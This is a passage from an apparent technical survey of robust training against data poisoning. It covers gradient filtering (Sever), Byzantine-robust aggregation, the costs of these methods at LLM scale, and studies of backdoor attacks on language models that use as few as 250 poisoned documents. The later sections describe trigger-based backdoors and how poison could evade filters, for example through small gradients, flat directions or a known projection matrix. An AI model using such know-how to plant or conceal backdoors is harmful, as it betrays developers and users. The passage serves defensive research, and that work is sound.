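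5. If the average score is below a constant times σ², where σ² is the largest variance that clean gradients should have in any direction, stop and return θ.
6. Otherwise draw a cut-off at random between zero and the largest score, remove every example that scores at or above it, and go back to step 1.

Steps 2 to 6 are essentially the randomised filter for means, applied to gradients.

Looking at gradients after training makes sense because of what training does. It stops when the average gradient is about zero. Suppose the outliers have dragged the model to a place where the clean examples still have a mean gradient m, pulling it back. The outliers' mean gradient m_O must cancel that pull:

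(1 − ε) · m + ε · m_O = 0, so m_O = −((1 − ε)/ε) · m

At 1% contamination, the outliers' average gradient has to be 99 times as large as the clean examples' average gradient, m, and point in the opposite direction. This adds (1 − ε)‖m‖²/ε to the variance of the gradients along m. Sever stops only when the variance is of order σ², so ‖m‖ is then at most of order σ√ε. The argument doesn't depend on what the poisoned examples look like. They may have ordinary features and a modest loss, as long as their gradients reinforce one another.

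### What Sever guarantees

Sever's main theorem, Theorem 2.1, has two regularity conditions. The dataset must contain a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples such that, at every parameter setting θ in the region the training procedure may search,

1. the covariance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction, and
2. the mean of the good examples' gradients is within σ√ε of the mean over the whole clean distribution.

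The losses must also be bounded below on that region. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the clean risk R. From such a point, no small move within the region lowers R faster than a rate of γ + O(σ√ε). Here γ is the corresponding limit for the ordinary training procedure on its own data. The number of parameters d does not appear in the bound.

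For convex losses, a nearly flat point is a nearly optimal one. The excess loss of a convex function is at most its slope times the distance to the minimum, so if the search region has radius r, then

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≤ O((σ√ε + γ) · r)

If R is also strongly convex, with curvature at least ξ, the bound on excess clean risk falls to order (σ²ε + γ²)/ξ. With σ, r, ξ and the hidden constants set to 1 and γ negligible, the bound at 1% contamination is 0.1 in the convex case and 0.01 in the strongly convex case. Strong convexity also bounds the error in the learned parameters, provided ξ is large enough relative to √ε.

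Sever's theorem still applies to a neural network if its conditions hold, but the network's loss is not convex, so a critical point may be a poor solution. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the loss is 1 and its slope is zero in every direction, but the loss is 0 at a = b = 1. Sever could return a = b = 0 without violating its theorem. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (2024) strengthens the guarantee to second-order critical points, which excludes points like this one, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. For certain problems, such as recovering a low-rank matrix, every second-order critical point is a global optimum. For networks in general, the guarantee still allows a bad local minimum, or a good one where the model has a backdoor.

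Sever's conditions are demanding even for convex losses, because one fixed set of good examples has to behave well at every θ. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, corrected an error in the original calculation and found that this takes of order dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here L limits how steeply any single example's loss can deviate from the average loss. If the data are Gaussian, there may be no such limit, and then the required number is infinite. Gao and colleagues went back to estimating the gradient robustly at each step, but they first round the parameters to the nearest point of a fine grid. Good examples then have to exist only at the grid points, and may differ from one point to the next. About d/ε examples are enough, and the excess risk is of order

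D · (σ√ε + σ√(d/n))

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the diameter of the search region. They also proved that no algorithm can do better under the same assumptions. A developer who knows only that the gradients have bounded variance therefore cannot reduce the contamination term below order Dσ√ε by collecting more data, or by devising a better algorithm.

### Sever's experiments

In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on linear models with a simpler filter than the one in the theorem. It removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, whereas the theorem's filter draws a random cut-off and runs until it meets a stopping condition. They compared Sever with six alternatives. One left the data alone, and another fitted models to many random subsets and kept the best one. The other four removed examples with unusual features, high loss,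 large gradients, or gradients far from the average, respectively.

The researchers tested Sever on spam classification, using 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus for training, each described by 5,116 features. They took the attack from work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang on evading outlier detectors, and tried many settings of it. With 1% poison, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, while the alternatives' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. A classifier trained on clean data had 3% error, so Sever prevented most of the damage, though its error was still more than double that.

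At 3% poison, two rounds of filtering left an error of 13.53% on the worst attack. Six of the 48 attacks were much harder to filter than the rest because some poisoned emails had zero gradient. The classifier was a support vector machine, which assigns zero loss to any training example it classifies correctly by a safe margin. Some of the poisoned emails had shifted the boundary so far that others fell on the side matching their false labels. Those others had zero loss and therefore zero gradient, so they looked harmless. After Sever removed the conspicuous emails and retrained, the boundary moved back, the hidden emails landed on the wrong side, and their scores rose. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

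The other real dataset concerned drug design. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, was used to predict protein activity from 410 features of 3,084 training compounds. The attackers wanted a model that always predicts zero. They gave every outlier features proportional to the direction in which the clean data pulled the weights away from zero, and a response with the opposite sign. When all the weights were zero, the outliers' pull therefore cancelled that of the clean data. Because the outliers numbered only 10% of the clean data, each needed a gradient ten times as large as the clean average, which is the imbalance Sever is designed to detect. Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded good examples and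 so increased the outliers' share.

The theorems do not cover any of these results, because the datasets were far too small. For spam classifiers of this kind, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that about d/ε examples are enough to bring the loss within order ε^(1/4) of the optimum. At 1% contamination, that means more than 500,000 emails, over a hundred times as many as they had, and the loss could still exceed the optimum by about 0.3. Their regression theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, or about 10¹⁵ for the drug data. The method therefore did much better in practice than its guarantees required, at least against the attacks they tried.

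### When other people's machines compute the gradients

Researchers have also developed robust training for a different setting, in which a server sends the current model to n workers, each worker computes a gradient on its own data, and the server combines the results. Up to f of the workers may be malicious and send anything. Researchers call these workers Byzantine, after a 1982 paper on unreliable components in distributed systems.

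This was once mainly a concern for models trained on phones or in hospitals, but strangers' computers now also help pretrain language models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that untrusted participants pretrained over the internet. The *Agora* project (2026) let anyone help train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, and machines from 330 contributors took part over 40 days.

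In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed that one malicious worker can control any weighted average of the workers' gradients. If it knows what the others will send, it can cancel their contributions and add the result it wants. Two malicious workers can also defeat a rule that chooses the gradient closest to all the others. One sends a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole group, and the other sends that centre, which the rule then selects.

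Their rule, Krum, closes this loophole by ignoring distant vectors. It scores each worker's gradient by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the gradient with the lowest score. A remote accomplice then has no effect on which gradient is chosen. Other rules, such as the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, work on one parameter at a time. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), on training across hospitals, still lists all three rules among the established methods.

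Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that with M workers holding N examples each, a share a of them malicious, training with the trimmed mean has a parameter error of order

a/√N + 1/√(NM)

for strongly convex losses. With 100 workers, 10% of them malicious, and 10,000 examples each, both terms are 0.001. That is far below the floor of order ε for an adversary who controls 10% of individual examples. The difference arises because each honest worker has already averaged 10,000 gradients, so the honest results lie close together and leave a malicious one little room to go unnoticed. But the argument assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. The formula also leaves out the dimension, and Yin and colleagues say that their dependence on it may not be optimal.

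Krum also weakens in high dimensions. Its proof requires the true gradient to be longer than the noise in one coordinate by a factor that grows with √d. With 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, and 10,000 parameters, the factor is about 2,100. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum. The condition therefore eventually fails for any given batch size.

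Practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients instead of just one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They measure a rule by the worst possible squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance among the honest gradients. For any rule, this coefficient is at least f/(n − 2f) when f of n workers are malicious, or 0.125 when 10 of 100 are. Their bounds put MultiKrum's coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 and Krum's between 1.2 and 6.6. However, this variance is summed over all coordinates, so if honest gradients have variance 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, a coefficient of 0.5 permits an error of about 71.

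A rule called SMEA avoids this by using the same principle as the filter. It averages the group of n − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Its error depends only on the variance in the worst direction, but the exact version has to compare every possible group of n − f workers. With 100 workers and ten to leave out, there are about 17 trillion groups.

### Malicious gradients and poisoned data

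A data poisoner has less freedom than a malicious worker because the training program computes the gradients and the poisoner can only choose the examples. Any guarantee against malicious gradients therefore also covers poisoned data, but it might be weaker than a guarantee designed for poisoned data alone.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one setting poisoning data is as powerful as sending malicious gradients that converge. In this setting, each user has a personal model, and training keeps a shared model close to all of the personal ones. The losses are convex, and any user who supplies enough consistent data gets the personal model that the data describe. Suppose a malicious user can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that converge. A particular personal model would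 produce the same final gradient, and the user can get that model by submitting enough examples labelled according to it. So such a gradient attack can reach a target exactly when some poisoned dataset can bring the shared model as close to it as the attacker likes.

The construction can work with relatively few crafted examples. For a classifier of handwritten digits trained on 60,000 honest examples, 2,000 crafted ones were enough for an effective attack. For linear regression, a single data point is enough, but its feature values have to grow with the number of users, which makes it easy to spot. The attacker can avoid this by submitting many points of ordinary size, but the number of points needed grows with the square of the number of users.

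The theorem does not cover most deep networks, because the data don't determine a unique setting of their parameters. It does apply to training only the last layer of a network, provided the attacker can create inputs with any internal representation it needs. It is also of little use for understanding defended training, because the 2022 analysis covers only plain averaging, as Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*.

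For robust rules, the answer depends on what one measures. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, looked at how close training gets to the lowest possible average loss on the honest workers' data. They considered losses whose slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum, which includes some non-convex ones. If f of n workers have entirely poisoned data, no gradient-based method of the usual kind can guarantee an excess loss below order

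(f/n) · ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differ from one another and μ measures the steepness. A version of the trimmed mean achieves the same order even against malicious gradients. By this measure, preparing for the stronger adversary costs nothing extra. The ζ² term also shows what happens to the encouraging figure of 0.001 when honest workers have different data. More examples per worker no longer help, because the server cannot tell an unusual honest worker from a malicious one.

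Boudou and colleagues instead studied how well the trained model generalizes to new data, and found that malicious gradients do more harm than poisoned data. They measured how much the loss on any one input can change when a single honest training example changes. For convex losses trained with SMEA, poisoned data add a term of order f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. When at least a third of the workers are malicious, malicious gradients add a term of order √(f/(n − f)) or more. In the worst case, malicious workers watch the messages, notice that one example has changed, and switch to a different attack, whereas a poisoner has to commit to a dataset before training starts. With fewer malicious workers, simulations still show a gap, but nobody has proved whether it is more than a constant factor.

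For a developer who trains in its own data centre, the more pressing difficulty is that shuffling spreads poisoned documents over all the machines. If 0.1% of the examples are poisoned and each machine averages 1,000 gradients, about 63% of the machines send an average that contains some poison. A server that compares these averages then has no clean majority to rely on. Farhadkhani and colleagues also analysed this case and found that when b of each machine's m examples are corrupt, the unavoidable excess loss is of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where σ² is now the total variance of single-example gradients over all coordinates. To reach that limit, each machine has to combine the gradients of its own examples robustly before it sends anything.

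In centralised training, the robust mean has to be applied to the gradients of individual examples, as in robust gradient descent and Sever. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes this as a general defence against data poisoning, using a faster filter at every training step. In support, it plots gradients from a randomly chosen step of several recent attacks, where the poisoned examples have much larger gradients than the clean ones. Those attackers had no reason to keep their gradients small, but an attacker who knew about the filter would, and would then need more poisoned examples to shift the mean by the same amount.

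## Do the assumptions and costs fit a large model?

Filtering per-example gradients with a guarantee requires a clean distribution, a limit on its variance, enough examples from it and a limit on ε. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that yields the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, uses 260 billion tokens. That is 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each.

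### Rare data in a mixed corpus

The theorems assume that the clean examples are independent draws from one distribution. Web text mixes languages, topics and styles, but a mixture still counts as one distribution. Independence is more doubtful, because sites copy text from one another and a single site can supply thousands of near-identical pages. The bigger problem is that mixing different kinds of text can increase the variance.

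Suppose documents in one small language make up 0.1% of the corpus, and their gradients lie 100 units from the rest along a direction in which the other documents' gradients have variance 1. The small language then adds about 0.001 · 100² = 10 to the variance in that direction. Poison with the same share and position would produce the same covariance matrix, so a filter that allows a variance of 1 removes either. The developer could raise the allowance to 11, but this multiplies the contamination error by √11, or about 3.3. The developer could instead count the language as contamination. The theorem then holds for the rest of the corpus, and the filter can delete all 260,000 documents in that language without violating it. If the deletion raised the model's loss on that language by 2, the average loss across the corpus would rise by only 0.002.

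There is also no obvious gap between common and rare material where the developer could set the allowance. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) analyses embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model. If token frequencies follow a power law, so do the variances of the embeddings. A few common tokens then account for most of the variance, and a long tail of rarer tokens accounts for the rest.

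Sever's experiments show that deleting unusual clean data can help. When Diakonikolas and colleagues planted only a few outliers in the drug data, every method achieved a lower test error than training on the clean data, probably because the methods also removed some natural outliers. But a lower average error does not mean that predictions improved for compounds like the ones removed.

Protecting a small group can mean deleting much more data than was poisoned. In the spam data, one class of email was much smaller than the other, and an attacker could have put all the poison in the smaller one. The defense therefore filtered each class separately. Over all rounds, it removed a share of each class equal to ε divided by the smaller class's share of the data. If the smaller class were a fifth of the data and ε were 3%, this rule would delete 15% of all emails. In a web corpus where the smallest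 group is 0.1% of the data and ε is 0.01%, it would delete a tenth of every group.

### An unknown contamination fraction

Robust estimation can work without knowing ε. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, observe that tight bounds on ε are not available in practice and show how to do without them. The analyst runs an existing estimator for a series of guesses at ε, each half the previous one. Each run gives an estimate and an error radius, which define a region that contains the true mean if the guess was high enough. The analyst keeps lowering the guess as long as the new region overlaps all the earlier ones. Going from 10% down to one in a million takes about 17 halvings. The final accuracy is within a constant factor of what the estimator would achieve if it were given ε.

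Experiments also suggest that a wrong guess about the contamination level often does little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true contamination at 20% and varied the assumed level from 1% to 46%. The assumed level barely affected most estimators' performance, though one based on gradient descent got worse when the guess was too low.

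However, Kamath mentions an exception for cases where the analyst knows neither ε nor the covariance. Language model developers are in this position. This matters in the example of the small language, where the same data could come from a clean distribution with high variance or a contaminated one with low variance. Developers could not determine which by collecting more data of the same kind.

### Variance that changes during training

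Sever's theorem requires the variance of clean gradients to stay within a limit σ² at every parameter setting that training may search. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) describes an experiment that trained nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text and compared gradients across batches. The deviations across batches were heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian, and the expected size of these deviations grew in proportion to the gradient itself.

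A single σ must therefore be large enough for the parameter settings with the largest gradients, such as those early in training. If gradients there are 50 times as large as near the end, σ is about 50 times as large as the final model would need, and the guarantee, which is of order σ√ε, is looser by the same factor. Robust gradient descent is less affected by this, but its proof requires a strongly convex loss, which a neural network does not have.

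The variance also differs greatly between directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues say Sever's main assumption is that the gradients have a small top singular value. This appeared to hold on their datasets, but they warn that in practice there are often a few large singular values and many small ones. This unevenness reduces the number of examples needed but weakens the guarantee.

### Counting the examples

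If the developer knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, reducing the error to order σ√ε takes about d/ε examples, ignoring constants. For 13 billion parameters and ε = 1%, that is 1.3 trillion examples, 5,000 times the 260 million documents in the corpus. Even if every token counted as an example, the corpus would be five times too small, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Some developers train on much more text than the compute-optimal amount, but even 13 trillion tokens would make only 13 billion documents, a hundredth of the number needed.

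At ε = 0.01%, the formula requires 130 trillion examples, although rarer poison should make the task easier. The number rises because the formula sets a smaller target error when there is less poison. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (2020) avoids this increase by setting the tolerated error separately from the corrupted fraction. A developer who accepts the accuracy attainable at 1% contamination needs 1.3 trillion examples, even if less of the data is poisoned.

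With 260 million documents, the sampling error σ√(d/n) is about 7σ, and the contamination error is 0.1σ. The plain average of clean gradients would have the same sampling error if the gradients had variance σ² in all 13 billion directions. But models trained with plain averages do well on new text, so the variance is presumably much smaller than σ² in most directions.

### Effective dimension

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved that the ordinary filter, like the reweighting methods of Oliveira and colleagues, has an error bound without d. The bound uses an effective dimension instead:

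r(Σ) = tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖

This is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. For example, data with variance 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in each of a million others have an effective dimension of 101. For a fixed probability of failure, the filter's error is of order

√(tr(Σ) · log r(Σ) / n) + √(‖Σ‖ · ε)

and the filter needs no advance knowledge of ‖Σ‖. Maleki and colleagues draw a similar lesson from high-dimensional statistics as a whole, where the number of dimensions is rarely the real obstacle if the data have enough structure.

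Ignoring the logarithm, sampling error stays below contamination error as long as n is at least r/ε, or equivalently, r is no larger than εn, the number of poisoned documents. With 1% of the corpus poisoned, or 2.6 million documents, r could be as high as 2.6 million. With 250 poisoned documents, r could be at most 250. When r exceeds εn, the bound still holds, but sampling error dominates it. Sampling error is spread over many directions, whereas an attacker may be able to concentrate contamination error in one.

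### What measured spectra show

Several measurements suggest that r is small. In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied fine-tuning that adds random noise to gradients to protect privacy. Large models tolerated the noise well, although in theory it should do more damage in larger models. This is possibly because the fine-tuning gradients lay mostly along a few principal components. *Sketchy* (2023) reports that the eigenvalues of gradient covariances fell off quickly throughout training in three settings.

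Exact figures are harder to trust. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that about 100 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in gradients from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But it used only 200 texts per model, which can reveal at most 200 directions. The paper warns against treating these estimates as properties of the full distribution. In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), fewer than 1,000 components captured 70% of the gradient at the output of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. Capturing 99.9% took up to 30,000 components for a batch of 500,000 tokens, and the number grew with batch size.

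Other papers measure the spread within the gradient of a single weight matrix, which is a different quantity from the covariance across documents. *Spectra* (2026) covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and reports that about 1.5% of directions had singular values 10 to 100 times as large as the rest. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) found heavy-tailed spectra in a 124-million-parameter model at checkpoints from the start of pretraining to the end. Both results are consistent with a few strong directions and a long tail, but neither paper gives a value for r.

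*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the effective dimension r. They describe the curvature of the loss, which is closely related but not identical to the covariance of the gradients. The paper discusses measurements of eigenvalues down to 1/1,500,000 of the largest. It uses a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is about i^(−0.96) times the largest, to estimate that this range includes about 3 million directions, or 2% of the parameters. As multiples of the largest eigenvalue, those 3 million eigenvalues sum to about 21. The other 147 million or so are each at most 1/1,500,000, so they add at most 98. The effective dimension of this model would therefore be below about 120. If the same power law held for all 13 billion parameters of the larger model, r would be about 39, and 3,900 documents would be enough at 1% contamination.

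So there may be enough examples after all, at least for estimating one average gradient. But r is small only because the largest variance is so big, and the contamination error, √(‖Σ‖ · ε), grows with that variance. Outliers can therefore go undetected in directions where clean data hardly vary, as they can whenever the covariance is unknown. Suppose the largest variance is σ², and clean gradients have a millionth of it in some direction. Outliers that make up 1% of the data can lie 10σ away in that direction without raising the variance there above σ². They shift the mean by 0.1σ, which is 100 times the clean gradients' standard deviation in that direction.

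Poison could plausibly exploit directions in which the clean loss is nearly flat. The scaling law for language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* relies on there being many such directions. If a trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, few clean documents have gradients that affect how the model responds to it.

The developer could set a separate allowance for each direction, but would first have to estimate the covariance. Known efficient methods need on the order of d² examples to estimate it accurately in every direction, which is 1.7 × 10²⁰ here. *Covariance Estimation* (2022) proves bounds for contaminated data that depend on effective dimension instead. However, these bounds limit the error relative to the largest variance, so even a small relative error can be many times the true variance in a direction where the variance is small.

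### One average or a whole training run

The effective-dimension bound applies to the mean of one fixed distribution, but during training the distribution of gradients changes as the parameters change. If the developer reuses the same documents at every step, the bound again includes the factor d, because one set of good documents then has to work for a number of parameter settings that grows exponentially with d.

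Using fresh documents at each step avoids this problem, and pretraining often does this because it typically uses most documents only once or a few times. But then n is the size of one batch. With 4,000 documents per batch and 1% contamination, sampling error dominates unless r is 40 or less.

Small amounts of poison are even harder to catch this way. The corpus divides into 65,000 batches, so with 250 poisoned documents, nearly every batch contains none and a few contain one. A single poisoned gradient of ordinary length adds no more variance than a clean one, and no other gradient in the batch shares its direction. Filtering each batch separately therefore can't reveal the direction that poisoned gradients share, although the poisoned documents may still together create a backdoor over the whole run. To find that direction, the developer has to compare gradients from many batches at the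 same parameter setting.

### Storing and recomputing gradients

At two bytes per number, one gradient of the 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 gigabytes, so gradients for 100 million documents would take 2.6 million terabytes. Even for GPT-2, which is about a hundredth of the size, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports 162 megabytes per example.

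The developer doesn't have to store the gradients, because power iteration can find the direction of greatest variance without storing them. It starts with a random direction v and repeatedly replaces it with the average of (gᵢ · v) gᵢ over all documents, rescaled to length 1. Here gᵢ is now the gradient of document i's loss minus the average gradient. The number gᵢ · v is the rate at which document i's loss rises as the parameters move along v, minus the average rate over all documents, so a program can compute it without computing gᵢ itself. The program then weights each document's loss by this number, and the gradient of the weighted sum, rescaled to length 1, is the new v.

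This procedure needs memory for only a few vectors the size of the model. It also preserves the filter's guarantee if it runs long enough to find a direction whose variance is close to the maximum. But each iteration takes roughly as much computation per document as training does. If pretraining uses each document once, 20 iterations over the whole corpus take about as much computation as 20 pretraining runs.

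### Random projections

A less demanding approach is to compute each gradient once and keep a short summary of it. A random projection multiplies the gradient by a random matrix, which reduces 13 billion numbers to thousands while roughly preserving lengths and angles. A long enough summary also preserves the variance in the worst direction. *Optimal approximate matrix product in terms of stable rank* (2015) shows that the required length depends on the stable rank, which is the same quantity as r, rather than on d. Preserving variances to within a fraction γ of the largest one takes on the order of r/γ² numbers. For r = 100 and γ = 0.1, that is 10,000 numbers. At two bytes each, summaries of 100 million documents would fit into 2 terabytes.

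The filter's guarantee then still holds, with a slightly larger error. But the projection must be independent of the data. An attacker who knew the matrix in advance could choose poison whose common direction almost disappears when projected, so the developer should draw the matrix after collecting the corpus.

Multiplying by such a matrix would also take about three times as much arithmetic as computing the gradient, for a document of 1,000 tokens. Practical methods therefore treat each layer separately and multiply its gradient matrix by a small random matrix on each side. This reduces the arithmetic enough to make the projection practical, but the projection's entries are no longer fully independent, and the simplest guarantees rely on that independence.

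### Low-rank gradients

The structure of a layer's gradient allows further savings. Each token's gradient is the product of a column and a row of numbers, and the document's gradient is the sum of these products. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing model behaviour to training data, can store the columns and rows without multiplying them out. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, the full gradient has 26 million entries, while the columns and rows for a 100-token document have about 1 million. They represent the gradient exactly, so the guarantee does not change. The saving shrinks as documents get longer, to a factor of 2.6 at 1,000 tokens.

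Other methods store only an approximation of each gradient. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) projects each layer's gradient, then stores the column and row whose product best approximates the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same representation to trace losses of safety back to training documents, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

This approximation can remove the signal a filter uses to detect poisoned documents. Suppose a poisoned document's gradient has a component of size 10 from its ordinary text and an unrelated component of size 3 that all the poisoned documents share. The approximation keeps the first and discards the second. If 1% of documents are poisoned, the shared component shifts the average gradient by 0.03, yet it doesn't appear in any stored summary. The guarantee then applies only to the approximated gradients, whereas training uses the real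 ones. LoRIF also compresses the gradients by keeping only the directions in which they vary most across documents. This second compression is safer because a filter looks for outliers along those same directions.

### What influence functions have cost in practice

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight. Like robust filtering, they need a gradient for every training example, so they indicate what computing resources filtering would need. In one test, the influence method LoRIF scored 233,000 training examples against 1,000 queries in 7 seconds. An earlier method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. LoRIF's largest test used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which Li and colleagues believe is the first demonstration of reusable influence scores at that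 scale. Computing gradients for each example is therefore feasible for fine-tuning datasets, but a pretraining dataset of 100 million documents has 26 times as many examples.

Compression also does well on this field's usual tests. For GPT-2, the one-bit projection method reduced storage from 162 megabytes to 384 kilobytes per example, and its scores predicted the results of retraining almost as well as an uncompressed method did. But these tests measure how well the scores predict the effect of removing ordinary examples, and an attacker would choose examples for which the compression works badly.

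### Faster filters

Theorists have also reduced the computation a filter needs once it has the gradients. An ordinary filter handles one direction at a time, so an attacker who places outliers in many perpendicular directions can force it to run for up to d rounds. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) avoids this by scoring points along many directions at once, giving each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its variance. When the weights grow slowly, the score is close to a point's distance from the average, and when they grow very quickly, it depends only on the direction of greatest variance. Random projections make the scores quick to approximate, so the method runs in time of about n·d while keeping the full error guarantee.

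This removes a real weakness, but most of the compute in training a language model goes to calculating gradients. Calculating one takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or 6,000 per parameter for a 1,000-token document, while going through the finished gradient once takes only about one per parameter. Dong and colleagues ran their outlier detector on data with at most 8,192 dimensions, and the model has about 1.6 million times as many parameters.

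A running time of n·d is also larger than it looks if n has to grow with d. Pensia (2024) points out in *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* that the total is then about d²/ε². For the 13-billion-parameter model and ε = 1%, this comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 80 times as many as the whole training run. The running time of his own algorithm can grow more slowly than d², but only with more than 10³² samples at 1% contamination, ignoring constants. The algorithm also assumes Gaussian data with a mean that is zero in almost every coordinate.

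Streaming algorithms save memory by reading examples one at a time without keeping them. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (2023) explains that a developer can store a filter as one direction and one threshold, then reapply it each time a document is read. Each direction takes as much space as the model itself, so a filter that needed d rounds would produce too many directions to store. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter whose number of rounds, and so of passes over the data, grows only like a power of log d, which keeps memory close to proportional to d.

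They also proved that a single pass can achieve the same order of error, but it needs about d²/ε examples instead of d/ε. For the 13-billion-parameter model at 1% contamination, that is about 1.7 × 10²² documents. The single-pass guarantee also assumes a weaker adversary, who corrupts the distribution before sampling instead of altering the sample afterwards. That assumption fits poison planted in web comments, but not images replaced through an expired domain.

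### Refitting after each round

Sever also retrains the model after every round of filtering. Its experiments used two to four rounds on models with at most 5,116 features, where retraining takes little compute. For the large model, three rounds would mean four training runs. Each round would also need at least one new pass over the corpus to compute gradients, because retraining changes every gradient and the summaries from the previous round can't be reused. Using a random projection, the whole process would take about seven times the compute of ordinary pretraining. Using 20 power iterations per round instead, it would take more than 60 times.

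Sever's theorem only requires each retraining to end near a critical point of the loss on the remaining documents, so the developer could continue from the current parameters with a fraction of the compute needed to start from scratch. However, the new critical point may be close to the old one and keep a backdoor that the deleted documents created. Compute-optimal pretraining also stops while further training would still reduce the loss, so the average gradient is not close to zero. The theorem's γ, which limits how steep the loss may still be where training stops, can then be larger than the error that filtering was meant to control.

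## How much poison do attacks on language models need?

Early experiments on poisoning pretraining data measured the amount of poison as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on it. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its confidential instructions after a trigger, and the third gave it false beliefs or a preference for certain products without any trigger. The fourth, which used a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

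These experiments could not show whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents, because every model trained on the same amount of data and the two always changed together.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed as the corpus grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the corpus. They used three random seeds for each combination, training 72 models in total.

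The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text had no visible effect on the backdoor. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size, and the similarity was strongest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

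A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training, and varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same batch made them less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

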